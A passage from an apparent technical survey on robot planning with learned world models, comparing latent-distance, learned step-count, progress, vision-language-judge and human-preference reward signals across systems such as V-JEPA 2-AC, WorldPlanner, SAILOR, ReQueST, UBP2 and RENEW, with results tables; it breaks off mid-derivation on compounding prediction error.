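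LaLa-World averaged 72.1% on the five tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best of the models trained separately for each domain. Adding captioned videos and image-editing examples raised its average on a wider set of tests only from 59.3 to 61.6. The extra data helped more when the researchers reworded the action phrases, which lowered performance by 6.8 points without that data and 0.6 points with it. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen that was absent from its training data, the model succeeded in 41% of attempts at reaching and 47% of attempts at placing objects. These results are good evidence that one dynamics model can serve several robots and settings. They are weaker evidence about different kinds of objective, because every test used distance to a goal image as the score.

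### Planning towards a picture with a real arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one of the more thorough tests on real robots. The researchers first trained a video encoder on 22 million videos and images, without action data. They then froze the encoder and trained a dynamics model on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm. The resulting system is called V-JEPA 2-AC, short for "action-conditioned".

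The robot videos included failures and had no labels for reward, task or success. Each frame came with the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the researchers calculated the actions from these. Training penalised errors in predicting one step ahead from real images, as well as errors after two steps, with the first prediction as the input for the second.

To plan towards a goal image, the system searches for actions that minimize

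$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ and the goal's latent state $z_g$. Each latent state has 360,448 numbers. In the comparison for which the researchers reported planning times, the planner looked one step ahead, sampling 800 actions in each of ten rounds. It took 16 seconds to choose each action. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm because the training data contained few larger ones.

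Looking only one step ahead is a problem for tasks such as picking up a cup and putting it elsewhere, because the gripper must first go to the cup. The researchers therefore did part of the planning themselves by dividing the task into three goal images: the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination and the cup in place. The planner worked toward the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

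The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The comparison system, Octo, is a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, and the researchers trained it further on the full dataset from which the 62 hours came.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
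| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results are strong for a system that had never operated in either laboratory, but the individual percentages are uncertain. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 13 of 20 trials at picking up a box but only 5 of 20 at grasping one, even though picking up a box requires grasping it. Chance and the different goal images may each explain part of the difference.

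The researchers also checked the score directly for one reaching task. The correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the score was best at about 5 cm. The direction was right, so a robot that replans after every movement can still reach the target. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position because it has to infer from the image which way the arm will move. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the tests.

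### Why latent distance may not measure progress

Latent distance to the goal can rank plans wrongly even when the dynamics model is accurate. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, the distances of the block and the gripper from their positions in the goal image. One plan puts the block in position but leaves the gripper 3 cm away. Another puts the gripper in position but leaves the block 2 cm away. The second plan gets the better score because its latent distance is 2 rather than 3, even though the task is to move the block.

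If the encoder doubled the first number and the dynamics model doubled its prediction of that number, the model would be just as accurate as before, but the second plan's distance would become 4 and the first plan would win. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a world model makes perfect predictions, and the latent directions from a state to two possible goals are linearly independent. Then another perfect world model exists that reverses which goal is closer, and the ratio between the two distances can be arbitrarily large.

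The theorem means that training for accurate prediction doesn't ensure that latent distance is a good score. Latent distance can still be a good score, but something else has to make it one, such as a pretrained encoder whose distances happen to suit the task.

An ordinary latent distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't be accurate for both when one takes more effort than the other. For example, a robot can push a block off a table in one step but may have no way to put it back.

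### Estimating the steps to a goal

A *functional distance* addresses both problems by estimating how many steps the robot needs to reach a goal. It can learn from the same log as the dynamics model, with no rewards from people. Training picks a recorded state as the goal and adjusts the estimate $\hat d$ towards

$$\hat d(z_t,z_g) = 1 + \hat d(z_{t+1},z_g),$$

with a value of zero once the robot reaches the goal. In this simplest form, it estimates how long the recorded behaviour would take. That may be much longer than necessary if the robot was wandering about, so practical methods try to favour shorter routes.

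Sommer and Schilling compared this kind of score with latent distance on LeWorldModel and PLDM, another world model trained without reward. The table shows success rates in percent for planning with the cross-entropy method. In the two-room task, the robot has to go through a doorway to reach the other room. In the cube task, an arm has to move a cube to a target. In the reaching task, a two-link arm has to closely match a target posture.

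| Task | LeWorldModel, latent distance | LeWorldModel, steps to goal | PLDM, latent distance | PLDM, steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3 | 73.0 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0 | 80.0 | 62.7 | 75.3 |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0 | 77.7 | 58.7 | 69.3 |
| Reaching, tight tolerance | 80.3 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 56.3 |

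The cube results look better than they are, because a robot that did nothing would score 56.0% on the nearer goals and 45.3% on the farther ones. On the farther goals with LeWorldModel, latent distance achieved only 23% of the possible improvement over doing nothing, while estimated steps achieved 59%.

The learned estimate did not help in the two-room task with PLDM and distant goals. But a planner that Sommer and Schilling trained to improve its own action sequences reached 94% with the same world model and estimate, which suggests that the search was the main problem. On the reaching task, the learned estimate made the cross-entropy planner worse but made little difference with two other search methods. Nothing blocks the arm in that task, so latent distance is probably already a good guide, and a second learned model adds errors.

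### WorldPlanner

Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPlanner*, built a system that can use several kinds of score with the same dynamics model. They controlled a robot arm by hand for roughly four hours, pushing objects around without a particular goal. They trained the following models on data from this play.

- **An action generator** proposes short action sequences like those in the play data. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, so it can produce different proposals for the same scene.
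- **A world model** predicts the next camera image from recent images and actions. It is also a diffusion model, and it needs only three denoising steps per prediction. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

The planner uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. It starts with the current image, asks the action generator for several short sequences and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. Every predicted outcome becomes a branch from which the planner can repeat the process. To choose a branch to explore, it calculates

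$$\frac{V}{n}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $V$ is the total score from earlier visits to the branch, $n$ is the number of those visits, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours branches that the planner has rarely tried. Suppose $N=10$ and $c=0.5$. A branch with eight visits and an average score of 0.6 gets 0.87, while a branch with two visits and an average of 0.5 gets 1.04, so the planner tries the less familiar branch.

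From there, the planner runs several longer rollouts and records the best total score that any of them reaches. One overrated rollout can make a branch look good, but the planner only accepts a plan after visiting its final state a minimum number of times. The action generator also reduces this risk, because it mostly proposes actions that the world model has learned to predict.

A full search takes several minutes, so the robot cannot repeat it after every movement. A second planner follows the resulting plan with MPC, planning 0.8 seconds ahead and executing 0.4 seconds at a time. If the robot strays too far from the plan, the tree search starts again.

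Khorrambakht and colleagues describe three kinds of reward:

- **Geometry.** An object tracker finds the object's position and orientation, and a formula compares them with the target.
- **Distance to a goal image.** DINOv2 encodes the predicted image and the goal image. The researchers can first mask out everything except the object of interest, so that the position of the gripper no longer affects the distance.
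- **Progress in videos.** A network looks at the first and last frames of a clip, then learns to give later frames higher scores than earlier ones. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the order of the frames in place of a person's choice.

The progress reward needs no labels, but it relies on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal. This assumption is reasonable for a demonstration but less so for a clip in which the robot wanders before succeeding.

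The researchers compared scores on Push-T from 100 starting positions. With the progress reward, 69% of plans brought the block within 2.5 cm of its target and close enough to the target angle. The figure was 52% with the geometric reward and 49% for the better of two policies that imitated human demonstrations. With a tolerance of 10 cm, the figures were 97%, 91% and 88%.

The progress reward probably did better because it gives credit for useful preparation. To turn the block, the robot may have to move around it first, and the geometric reward gives no credit for that because the block gets no closer to the target. The progress reward was trained on fewer than 100 videos of people completing the task, in which such movements led to success. The policies were trained on the same demonstrations, so this version of the system did use task-specific data, although the world model didn't.

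All 100 trials took place inside the world model, which gave the planner an advantage. If the model wrongly predicted that a push would turn the block, the planner could choose that push and the test would count it as a success. The imitation policies did not search the model for actions, so they did not have this advantage. The researchers also ran plans on the real robot and showed three successful examples, but those do not give a success rate.

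They also showed that the world model can be used for different objectives. By changing the mask on the goal image, they used it to plan how to move either three cubes or only one. In some of the single-cube plans, the robot used another cube to push it. These examples support keeping the score separate, but they again come without success rates.

### Scoring imagined images

TD-MPC trains its reward model on predicted states, so the reward model can learn to allow for systematic errors in the dynamics model. A score attached afterwards is usually trained only on real images. WorldPlanner, for example, trains its progress reward on recordings of the robot, but its planner applies that reward to images generated by the world model.

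If a predicted image is blurred or distorted, the score may be almost arbitrary. WorldPlanner's diffusion model helps by making each predicted image look realistic. But a realistic image can still show something that would not happen. Zhou and colleagues tested a video-generation model whose images looked convincing but sometimes changed in impossible ways from one moment to the next.

Sommer and Schilling found a similar error in LeWorldModel's predictions for the cube task. When the gripper missed the cube, the world model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper. Even a perfect method of scoring the predicted state would count the cube as picked up. The researchers collected failed attempts, retrained the world model on them and then retrained their planner. Success on nearby goals rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. False grasps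 became much less common, though the researchers still don't know when such errors will return.

Another option is to train the score on predicted images, paired with what really happened. This would restore some of TD-MPC's protection. But the score would depend on the errors of one dynamics model, and engineers might have to retrain the score whenever they changed that model.

### Vision-language models as judges

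A vision-language model can judge images from a written instruction, so it needs neither a goal image nor training for the task. An engineer might show it five frames and ask whether the robot has put a nut on a peg. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated task called Assemble-Nut by training a policy with the model's answer after each step as the reward. The policy collected more and more reward but never put the nut on the peg.

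They then measured how often the model made mistakes on clips from successful demonstrations. Some clips stopped before the robot had finished, and a false success means the model labeled an unfinished task complete. Demo2Reward, the remedy in the table, rewrites the instruction.

| Task | False successes, before | False successes, after | True successes recognised, before | True successes recognised, after |
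|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

With the can, the model often reported success as soon as the robot had picked it up. On Assemble-Nut, its rate of false successes was 5.3%, but it recognised only 0.6% of the finished clips, so it was more likely to report success when the robot had failed than when it had succeeded.

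Demo2Reward uses a second vision-language model to improve the instruction. This model sees a demonstration with correct labels and some of the judge's mistakes, then proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the proposal if it increases

$$\text{share of unfinished clips judged correctly} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips judged correctly}.$$

The small weight makes avoiding false successes far more important than recognising real ones. A judge that always answered "no" would score 1.00, while the final instruction for the can task scored about 1.007. Optimisation can therefore get stuck on an instruction that makes the judge always answer "no", so the researchers ran the optimisation ten times for each task and kept the best result.

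The final instruction for Assemble-Nut described the nut as a grey ring-like object and required it to rest fully on the peg. Policies trained with the new instructions had success rates up to 40% higher in simulation. After about 100 attempts at putting a lid on a pot, a real robot's success rate was about 20% higher with the new instruction than with the original.

Gumbsch and colleagues used the judge to train policies, so their experiments don't measure how well it would work in a planner. Planning could be harder because the judge would evaluate many candidates for every action. If all 512 of a planner's candidates failed and the judge had the original error rate for Assemble-Nut, it would wrongly label about 27 of them as successes.

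Rewriting the instruction would reduce that risk, but an error rate of 0% on a few demonstrations doesn't mean the judge will never make the mistake. The simulated tasks used three demonstrations each, and the researchers measured these rates on the same clips they had used to choose the instruction. Even if the judge made no errors on 300 independent unfinished clips, its true error rate could still be 1%, or about five false successes among 512 failed plans.

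The number of missed successes also matters for planning. A planner can usually do without some good plans, because it can find others. But if only a few candidates would work and the judge recognises 15% of them, the judge may reject them all. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't help the planner choose between two unfinished plans, so the planner would need another score to guide it towards success.

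### Goal-aware prediction

Under the second view, the dynamics model gets no information about which details matter, so it may use much of its capacity on irrelevant ones. In 2020, Suraj Nair, Silvio Savarese and Chelsea Finn proposed a compromise called *goal-aware prediction*. Their model takes the current image and a goal image, and predicts the difference between the goal and each future image.

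If a cup is in the same place in the goal image and the future image, the difference between the images is zero there, and the model has little to represent. If a block has to move, its position affects the difference, so the model has to predict it well. Training needs no reward because the last image of any recorded sequence can serve as the goal for the earlier ones. Nair and colleagues found that models trained to predict this difference were better at predicting the relevant parts of a scene and led to better planning than standard models that did not use the goal.

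Like value equivalence, this method lets a model be wrong about things that don't affect the task. But here the goal can change each time the robot plans, so one model can be used for many goals without a separate reward for each.

The compromise leaves the engineers less free to change the score later. If they add a penalty for disturbing the cup, the model may have learned little about how the cup moves.

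## The third view: learn the reward from people with the dynamics model in the loop

WorldPlanner trains its progress reward on recordings of a robot, then uses it to score states that a dynamics model predicts and a planner selects. Researchers who hold the third view want to correct the reward model in those states. They run the planner with the current reward model, either in the environment or in the dynamics model, and use people's demonstrations or answers to find where the reward model is wrong.

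A reward model that overrates one plan in a thousand would do very well on a random test set. But TD-MPC's planner scores about 3,000 candidates for every action. If those candidates resembled the test set, about three would have inflated scores, and the planner could easily pick one of them. Additional random clips for labelling would rarely include those plans, whereas a person who watches the plans the planner scores highest would see them quickly.

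TD-MPC also learns from the states its planner reaches, but a simulator gives it a reward at every step. People can answer only a limited number of questions, so the choice of questions matters much more when the reward is learned from them.

### Learning a cost from a video

Learning a reward from demonstrations is usually called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The model-based kind uses a dynamics model to predict what the robot would do under each candidate reward. *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das, Bechtle and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a Kuka arm, using a camera to observe the workspace.

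They first trained two networks. One finds four *keypoints* in an image, most of them on the object in the gripper. The other, a dynamics model, predicts how the keypoints and the arm's joint angles change after each command. The cost is a weighted sum of the squared distances between the keypoints and their places in the goal image. The system then learns a separate weight for each keypoint and direction.

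1. Start with commands that keep the arm still.
2. Predict where the keypoints would go, and compute the cost with the current weights.
3. Improve the commands by following the gradient of the cost back through the dynamics model.
4. Predict the keypoints again under the improved commands, and measure how far they are from the demonstrated keypoints at each step.
5. Calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the improved commands, and through them the distance from the demonstration. Adjust the weights to reduce that distance, then repeat.

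With $\psi$ for the weights, $C_\psi$ for the cost, $u$ for the commands and $\hat\tau(u)$ for the predicted path of the keypoints, the last step is

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\, \nabla_\psi \big\lVert \tau_{\text{demo}} - \hat\tau\big(u - \alpha \nabla_u C_\psi\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are the step sizes for the commands and the weights.

Suppose a single point is 10 cm from its goal, a command of $u$ moves it $u$ cm, and the cost is the squared distance times a weight $\psi$. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$, one planning step produces a command of $0.2\psi$ cm. With a weight of 1, the point moves only 0.2 cm, but the demonstration moves it the full 10 cm, so training raises the weight to 50. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the weight would settle at 25. The learned cost therefore depends on the planner as well as the task. Das and colleagues consider this an advantage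 because nobody has to rescale the cost by hand.

The first hardware task was to move an object sideways. The system learned its costs from either one or ten automatically generated demonstrations and was tested on five others. The learned costs brought the object considerably closer to its goal than an unweighted distance or an older method of inverse reinforcement learning, and one demonstration worked about as well as ten. The system gave small weights to vertical movement and to a keypoint in the background, neither of which had varied much in the demonstrations. However, the researchers measured the object's final position as predicted by the dynamics model, so a plan that worked only in the model would have counted as a success.

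In the second task, the arm had to place a bottle on a shelf after the system had seen one video of a person doing it. The bottle first moves sideways and then down. This time the researchers ran the plans on the robot and measured the mean squared distance between the final keypoints and the goal.

| Cost | First starting position | Second starting position, nearer the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted distance | 26.96 | 15.76 |
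| Learned, one weight per keypoint and direction | 40.99 | 3.61 |
| Learned, separate weights for every step | 6.12 | 3.53 |
| Learned, weights that vary smoothly over time | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The learned time-varying costs put more weight on sideways distance early and on vertical distance later. A fixed set of weights cannot express that order, which may be why it failed from the farther position. One bottle and one video are weak evidence for a general method, but they show that a cost inferred through a learned dynamics model can work on a real arm.

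### SAILOR

A robot that imitates demonstrations often fails after a small mistake, because the demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) address this in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* by learning a world model and a reward model from both the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.

SAILOR starts from a diffusion policy that imitates the demonstrations and proposes eight steps at a time. An MPPI planner samples corrections to this proposal, uses the world model to predict their results, and scores them with the reward model and a terminal value.

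The reward model rates how much a latent state resembles those in the demonstrations. Its training minimizes

$$\text{average score of the robot's states} - \text{average score of the demonstrated states},$$

with a penalty that keeps the scores from changing too sharply. The robot's states come from running the planner, at least after an initial phase that uses the imitation policy alone. If the planner finds a way of getting high scores that no demonstrator used, those states enter the training data and their scores fall. This is how SAILOR keeps its reward model accurate where the planner goes, without asking anyone for more labels.

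Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, including opening a door and using a tool to poke a cube. Given the same demonstrations, SAILOR beat the diffusion policy on all of them. The policy stopped improving at about 100 demonstrations, and even with 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR had, it did worse. Only SAILOR could practise in the simulator, which gave it an advantage, so the researchers also tested a method that practised against a learned reward but had no world model. That method could not match SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

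They also checked whether a more thorough search would exploit the reward model. Performance rose as the number of samples per search approached 256, the number SAILOR uses in training, and did not fall with eight times as many. This is encouraging, but the search only covers corrections to a sensible proposal, and the terminal value includes a penalty for disagreement among five value networks. A planner that could try any action would be a harder test of the reward model.

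### Asking about imagined behaviour

Demonstrations show what people do, but a designer may also want to ask people about situations no demonstrator has been in. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which uses a learned dynamics model to generate such situations. A person labels each imagined step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several reward networks learn to predict the labels.

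ReQueST searches for four kinds of trajectory to show people:

- Ones on which the reward networks disagree, since a label there is likely to change them.
- Ones with the highest predicted reward, to catch cases where the reward model is too generous.
- Ones with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states that the robot would rarely reach.
- Ones unlike any that people have already labelled.

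If $J(\tau)$ measures how well a trajectory $\tau$ serves one of these purposes, ReQueST looks for the trajectory that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model. Without the second term, the search can produce trajectories that nobody could make sense of. If $\lambda$ is too large, it produces only ordinary ones. When the labelling is over, the robot plans with the learned reward and the same dynamics model.

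In a two-dimensional navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the robot never entered one. The comparison methods, which learned from behaviour in the training environment, did not learn about any unsafe states, and their robots failed 75% of the time. People can answer ReQueST's questions without the robot moving, but the dynamics model first needs data, which in these experiments came from random actions. Random actions could be unsafe on a real robot.

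Reddy and colleagues used simulated human labellers. In 2022, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with human raters in 3D environments, where an agent had to collect objects. They reported far less unsafe behaviour than with standard reinforcement learning.

Labelling every step is slow. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023), the person only compares two imagined trajectories. The method, MoP-RL, reuses some of the candidate trajectories that its planner has already rolled out. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, so candidates from early rounds are varied, while those from the last round score highest under the current reward model. If the reward model is wrong, the person sees the resulting trajectories and can correct the model while the robot is still learning.

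MoP-RL picks the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Each of several reward networks gives a probability $p_i$ that the person will prefer the first trajectory. With $H$ for entropy, which measures how uncertain an answer is, the expected information is

$$H\big(\text{average of the } p_i\big) - \text{average of the } H(p_i).$$

If two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. If both give 0.5, it is zero, because both networks predict that the person is equally likely to choose either option, so neither answer would be evidence for one network over the other.

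In a simple maze, MoP-RL succeeded every time after 60 comparisons and 30 training runs. PEBBLE, a method without a dynamics model, needed the same number of comparisons and 200 runs. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to train its dynamics model, against 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration, so it needed more runs in total. MoP-RL saves runs when the same dynamics model is reused for people with different preferences. At these rates, and if PEBBLE could reuse its exploration too, MoP-RL would need fewer runs in total from the sixth person on.

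MoP-RL had a clearer advantage when the system saw the maze only as an image. It succeeded 25% of the time, or 69% when it started with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE always failed despite having more runs. The answers again came from a program, which made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were nearly equal.

### UBP2

MoP-RL trains its dynamics model before it learns the reward. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with no data and learns both at once. It replaces the logged rewards in TD-MPC2 with comparisons, and uses several networks each for reward, dynamics and value. The value networks learn from predicted rewards, so errors in the reward model also affect the value estimates.

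The planner gives extra credit to plans whose outcome is uncertain. Its score for a candidate is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H \big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\mu^r_t$ is the average predicted reward at step $t$, and $\mu^q_H$ is the average terminal value. The three $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value, mostly by how much the networks disagree. The planner adds these terms to a plan's score as a bonus. Suppose one plan has a predicted total of 6.0 and a bonus of 0.2, and another has a total of 5.0 and a bonus of 1.5. The planner picks the second, because it scores 6.5 against 6.2. If that plan turns out well, the robot has found something better, and if it turns out badly, the new data should lower the plan's score next time. Pessimistic planners subtract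 such terms instead.

UBP2 also adjusts the three weights during training. A weight rises when the current policy's actions are less uncertain than those of a slowly updated copy, and falls when they are more uncertain.

Unlike ReQueST and MoP-RL, UBP2 collects human feedback only on behavior the robot has performed. It draws pairs of ten-step clips from the log, and each reward network gives a probability that the first clip is better. UBP2 scores each pair by adding the average of these probabilities to their standard deviation, then requests answers for the highest-scoring pairs.

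With this rule, UBP2 favours pairs in which the first clip is probably better but some of the networks predict otherwise. If four networks all predict with certainty that the first clip is better, the score is 1. An even split also scores 1, while three for the first clip and one for the second scores 1.18. In the harder tasks, this rule worked better than choosing pairs by disagreement or by entropy.

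#### Results on Meta-World

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using 500 to 10,000 comparisons per task. They used the simulator's true reward to decide every comparison, so no people took part. After the last comparison, a learned policy replaced the planner.

UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the whole of training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for MRN, two methods without a dynamics model. The average covers all of training, so it mainly reflects how quickly a method learns. UBP2's largest gains over the plain model-based version, which has no bonuses or optimistic questions, came on harder tasks. It averaged 77.7% against 43.7% on opening a drawer, and 36.4% against 1.1% on sweeping an object into a hole. RUNE did almost as well as UBP2 on the sweeping task, with 35.5%, and was slightly better at pressing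 a coffee machine's button.

The next table shows how the method performed when the researchers removed parts of it. The last column gives each version's largest gap, on any task, from the best version for that task.

| Version | Average success (%) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1 | 13.8 |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5 | 15.8 |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3 | 34.9 |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8 | 26.0 |
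| Without the optimistic choice of questions | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| Without any of these | 62.6 | 37.8 |

The choice of questions made a large difference, which supports the third view. The bonus for uncertain rewards added only 0.6 points, possibly because the choice of questions already takes that uncertainty into account. Small differences mean little here anyway, because the reduced versions had five training runs per task and some of their standard errors exceeded 20 points.

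In another test, the researchers reversed the bonuses after training so that the planner avoided uncertain plans. Success fell on all four tasks they tried, from 77.7% to 30.8% for the drawer but only from 89.5% to 85.9% for a tap. They suspect that disagreement among the networks helps guide exploration but is a poor measure of risk. But the usual tests ran the learned policy instead of the planner, so the reversed bonuses may not account for the whole drop.

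#### The regret bound

Nabail and colleagues also prove a bound on *cumulative regret*, the total return the robot loses over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy:

$$R_N \le O\Big(H^3 \sqrt N\, \big(\Gamma_d^{3/2} + \Gamma_r^{3/2}\big) + e_N\Big).$$

$\Gamma_d$ and $\Gamma_r$ measure how much there is to learn about the dynamics and the reward, and $e_N$ is the accumulated error of the value estimates. If the right-hand side grows more slowly than $N$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. This requires each $\Gamma$ to grow more slowly than the cube root of $N$, which holds for very smooth functions but not for every kind of function the theory allows.

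The proof makes several assumptions:

- The true dynamics and reward are continuous and have limited complexity, and the reward is bounded.
- Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, represent both. Their real errors stay within a known multiple of the error bars.
- The value estimates have a bounded error in each episode, and the sum of these errors grows more slowly than $N$.
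- Uncertainty about the value is proportional to the uncertainty about reward and dynamics that lies ahead.
- The planner always finds the plan with the best score.

UBP2 itself uses neural networks, and Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' disagreement may not reliably indicate their error. The bound also omits the error from learning a reward through comparisons, which is the part that involves people. The bound is therefore better evidence for optimistic planning in general than for learning from preferences.

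### A reward fitted to the wrong dynamics

Learning the reward through a dynamics model makes the reward depend on that model. In the example of the point 10 cm from its goal, suppose the dynamics model predicts that each command moves the point only half as far as it really does. Training then settles on a weight of 200 instead of 50, and the planner commands a move of 20 cm. The predicted motion matches the demonstration exactly, but the real point overshoots by 10 cm.

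The engineers then notice the error in the dynamics model and correct it, but keep the same cost function. The planner's command becomes 40 cm, and the point overshoots by 30 cm. Replanning would increase the error, because each new command is four times the remaining distance. The weight of 200 had compensated for part of the model's error, so correcting only the model makes control worse.

A planner that searched until it found the lowest cost would not have this problem, since multiplying a cost by a constant does not move its minimum. But other errors would still get into the reward. Suppose people push the block straight across a felt mat, and the dynamics model wrongly predicts that felt slows the block down. Under that model, the route looks like a poor choice unless people benefit from having the block on the mat. Inverse reinforcement learning may therefore add a reward for touching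 the mat. That reward remains after the engineers correct the dynamics model, and the robot may take a longer route just to cross the mat.

Das and colleagues kept one dynamics model for each task, so their results do not show how often this happens. The obvious remedy is to store the demonstrations and refit the cost function whenever the dynamics model changes. SAILOR does something similar by continuing to train both models during practice. This takes computing time but no further work from people.

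### What comparisons leave open

Even with a perfect dynamics model, comparisons do not determine a single reward. Nabail and colleagues describe an equivalence class, the set of all rewards that would lead to the same answers, and aim to learn any member of it. Whether any member is good enough depends on how the planner uses the reward.

Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the block reaches its mark, so the robot should finish quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the total for each ten-step clip by 20, so it doesn't change how any two clips compare. It also doesn't affect a planner that always adds up rewards over the same number of steps. But if the episode ends when the block arrives, the robot now earns 1 for every step before it finishes, so it does best by never finishing. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the mistake.

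Answers that contain no mistakes constrain the learned reward even less. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 8. A reward model that rates them 0, 25 and 64 puts them in the same order, so it predicts every answer correctly. But a planner may have to choose between a guaranteed 5 and an even chance of 0 or 8. By the true values, the guaranteed outcome is better, with 5 against an average of 4, while the learned reward favours the gamble, with 32 against 25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people's mistakes help to show how far apart the values are, because people mix up outcomes more often when the values are close. MoP-RL's simulated labeller never makes mistakes, so its answers lack that information.

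### Preferring the impossible

People who judge imagined behaviour may also reward errors in the dynamics model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the dynamics model wrongly lets a robot pass through a wall. One imagined route goes around the wall and reaches the goal in seven steps, and another goes through it and takes three. A person asked which is better may well choose the shorter one. The planner then has a reward model that scores the route through the wall higher, as well as a dynamics model that predicts the route will work.

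ReQueST's realism term gives little protection, because it relies on the same dynamics model. If that model assigns a high probability to passing through the wall, the term counts the route as realistic. UBP2 avoids the problem by showing people only what the robot has done, but then the robot has to do something dangerous before anyone can object to it.

The remedy that Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose is to ask a different question, namely which trajectory is more physically plausible. The answers train the dynamics model instead of the reward model. Their method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the total reward of a clip with the log of its probability under the dynamics model,

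$$\ell(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \hat p\,(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

If people judge the route around the wall more plausible, training makes the steps of that route more probable and the steps of the route through the wall less probable. RENEW is the version in which most of the questions to people are about situations where several dynamics models make different predictions.

A choice between two clips carries much less information than a recorded transition. Without that targeting, a model of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, needed a million comparisons to get about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing a model that already works fairly well takes far fewer comparisons. The table shows the percentage of transitions that models of four mazes predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

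| Maze size | Before | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Random questions can also make the model less accurate. On Sokoban, 100,000 of them raised the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on random questions overwrites what the model had already learned correctly.

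As in most of the preference experiments, a program gave the answers. It compared each imagined transition with the true one, so it could detect errors of any size. The researchers measured how well the models predicted but did not test whether a planner did better with the repaired models. They expect people to be good at spotting gross violations, such as a robot inside a wall, and do not aim to correct subtler physics. But a planner can also exploit small errors, such as a prediction that a block will slide 1 cm too far, which few people watching the clip would notice.

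## How errors in predicted dynamics and predicted reward add up along a plan

If the reward model overrates one step of a plan, only that step's score is wrong. But if the dynamics model predicts that a block will slide 1 cm too far, every later prediction starts from the wrong place, and every later score may be wrong too. A short calculation shows how large the combined error can get, and how much reward a planner can lose by relying on its models.

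### How the state error grows

Take one fixed sequence of actions. Let $s_t$ be the state the robot would really reach after $t$ actions, $\hat s_t$ the predicted state, and $e_t$ the distance between them. Two assumptions limit how fast $e_t$ can grow. A single prediction misses by at most $\varepsilon_F$, and the real dynamics $f$ stretch distances by a factor of at most $L$, the *Lipschitz constant*. If two states are 1 cm apart and the robot takes the same action in both, the next states are at most $L$ cm apart. Then

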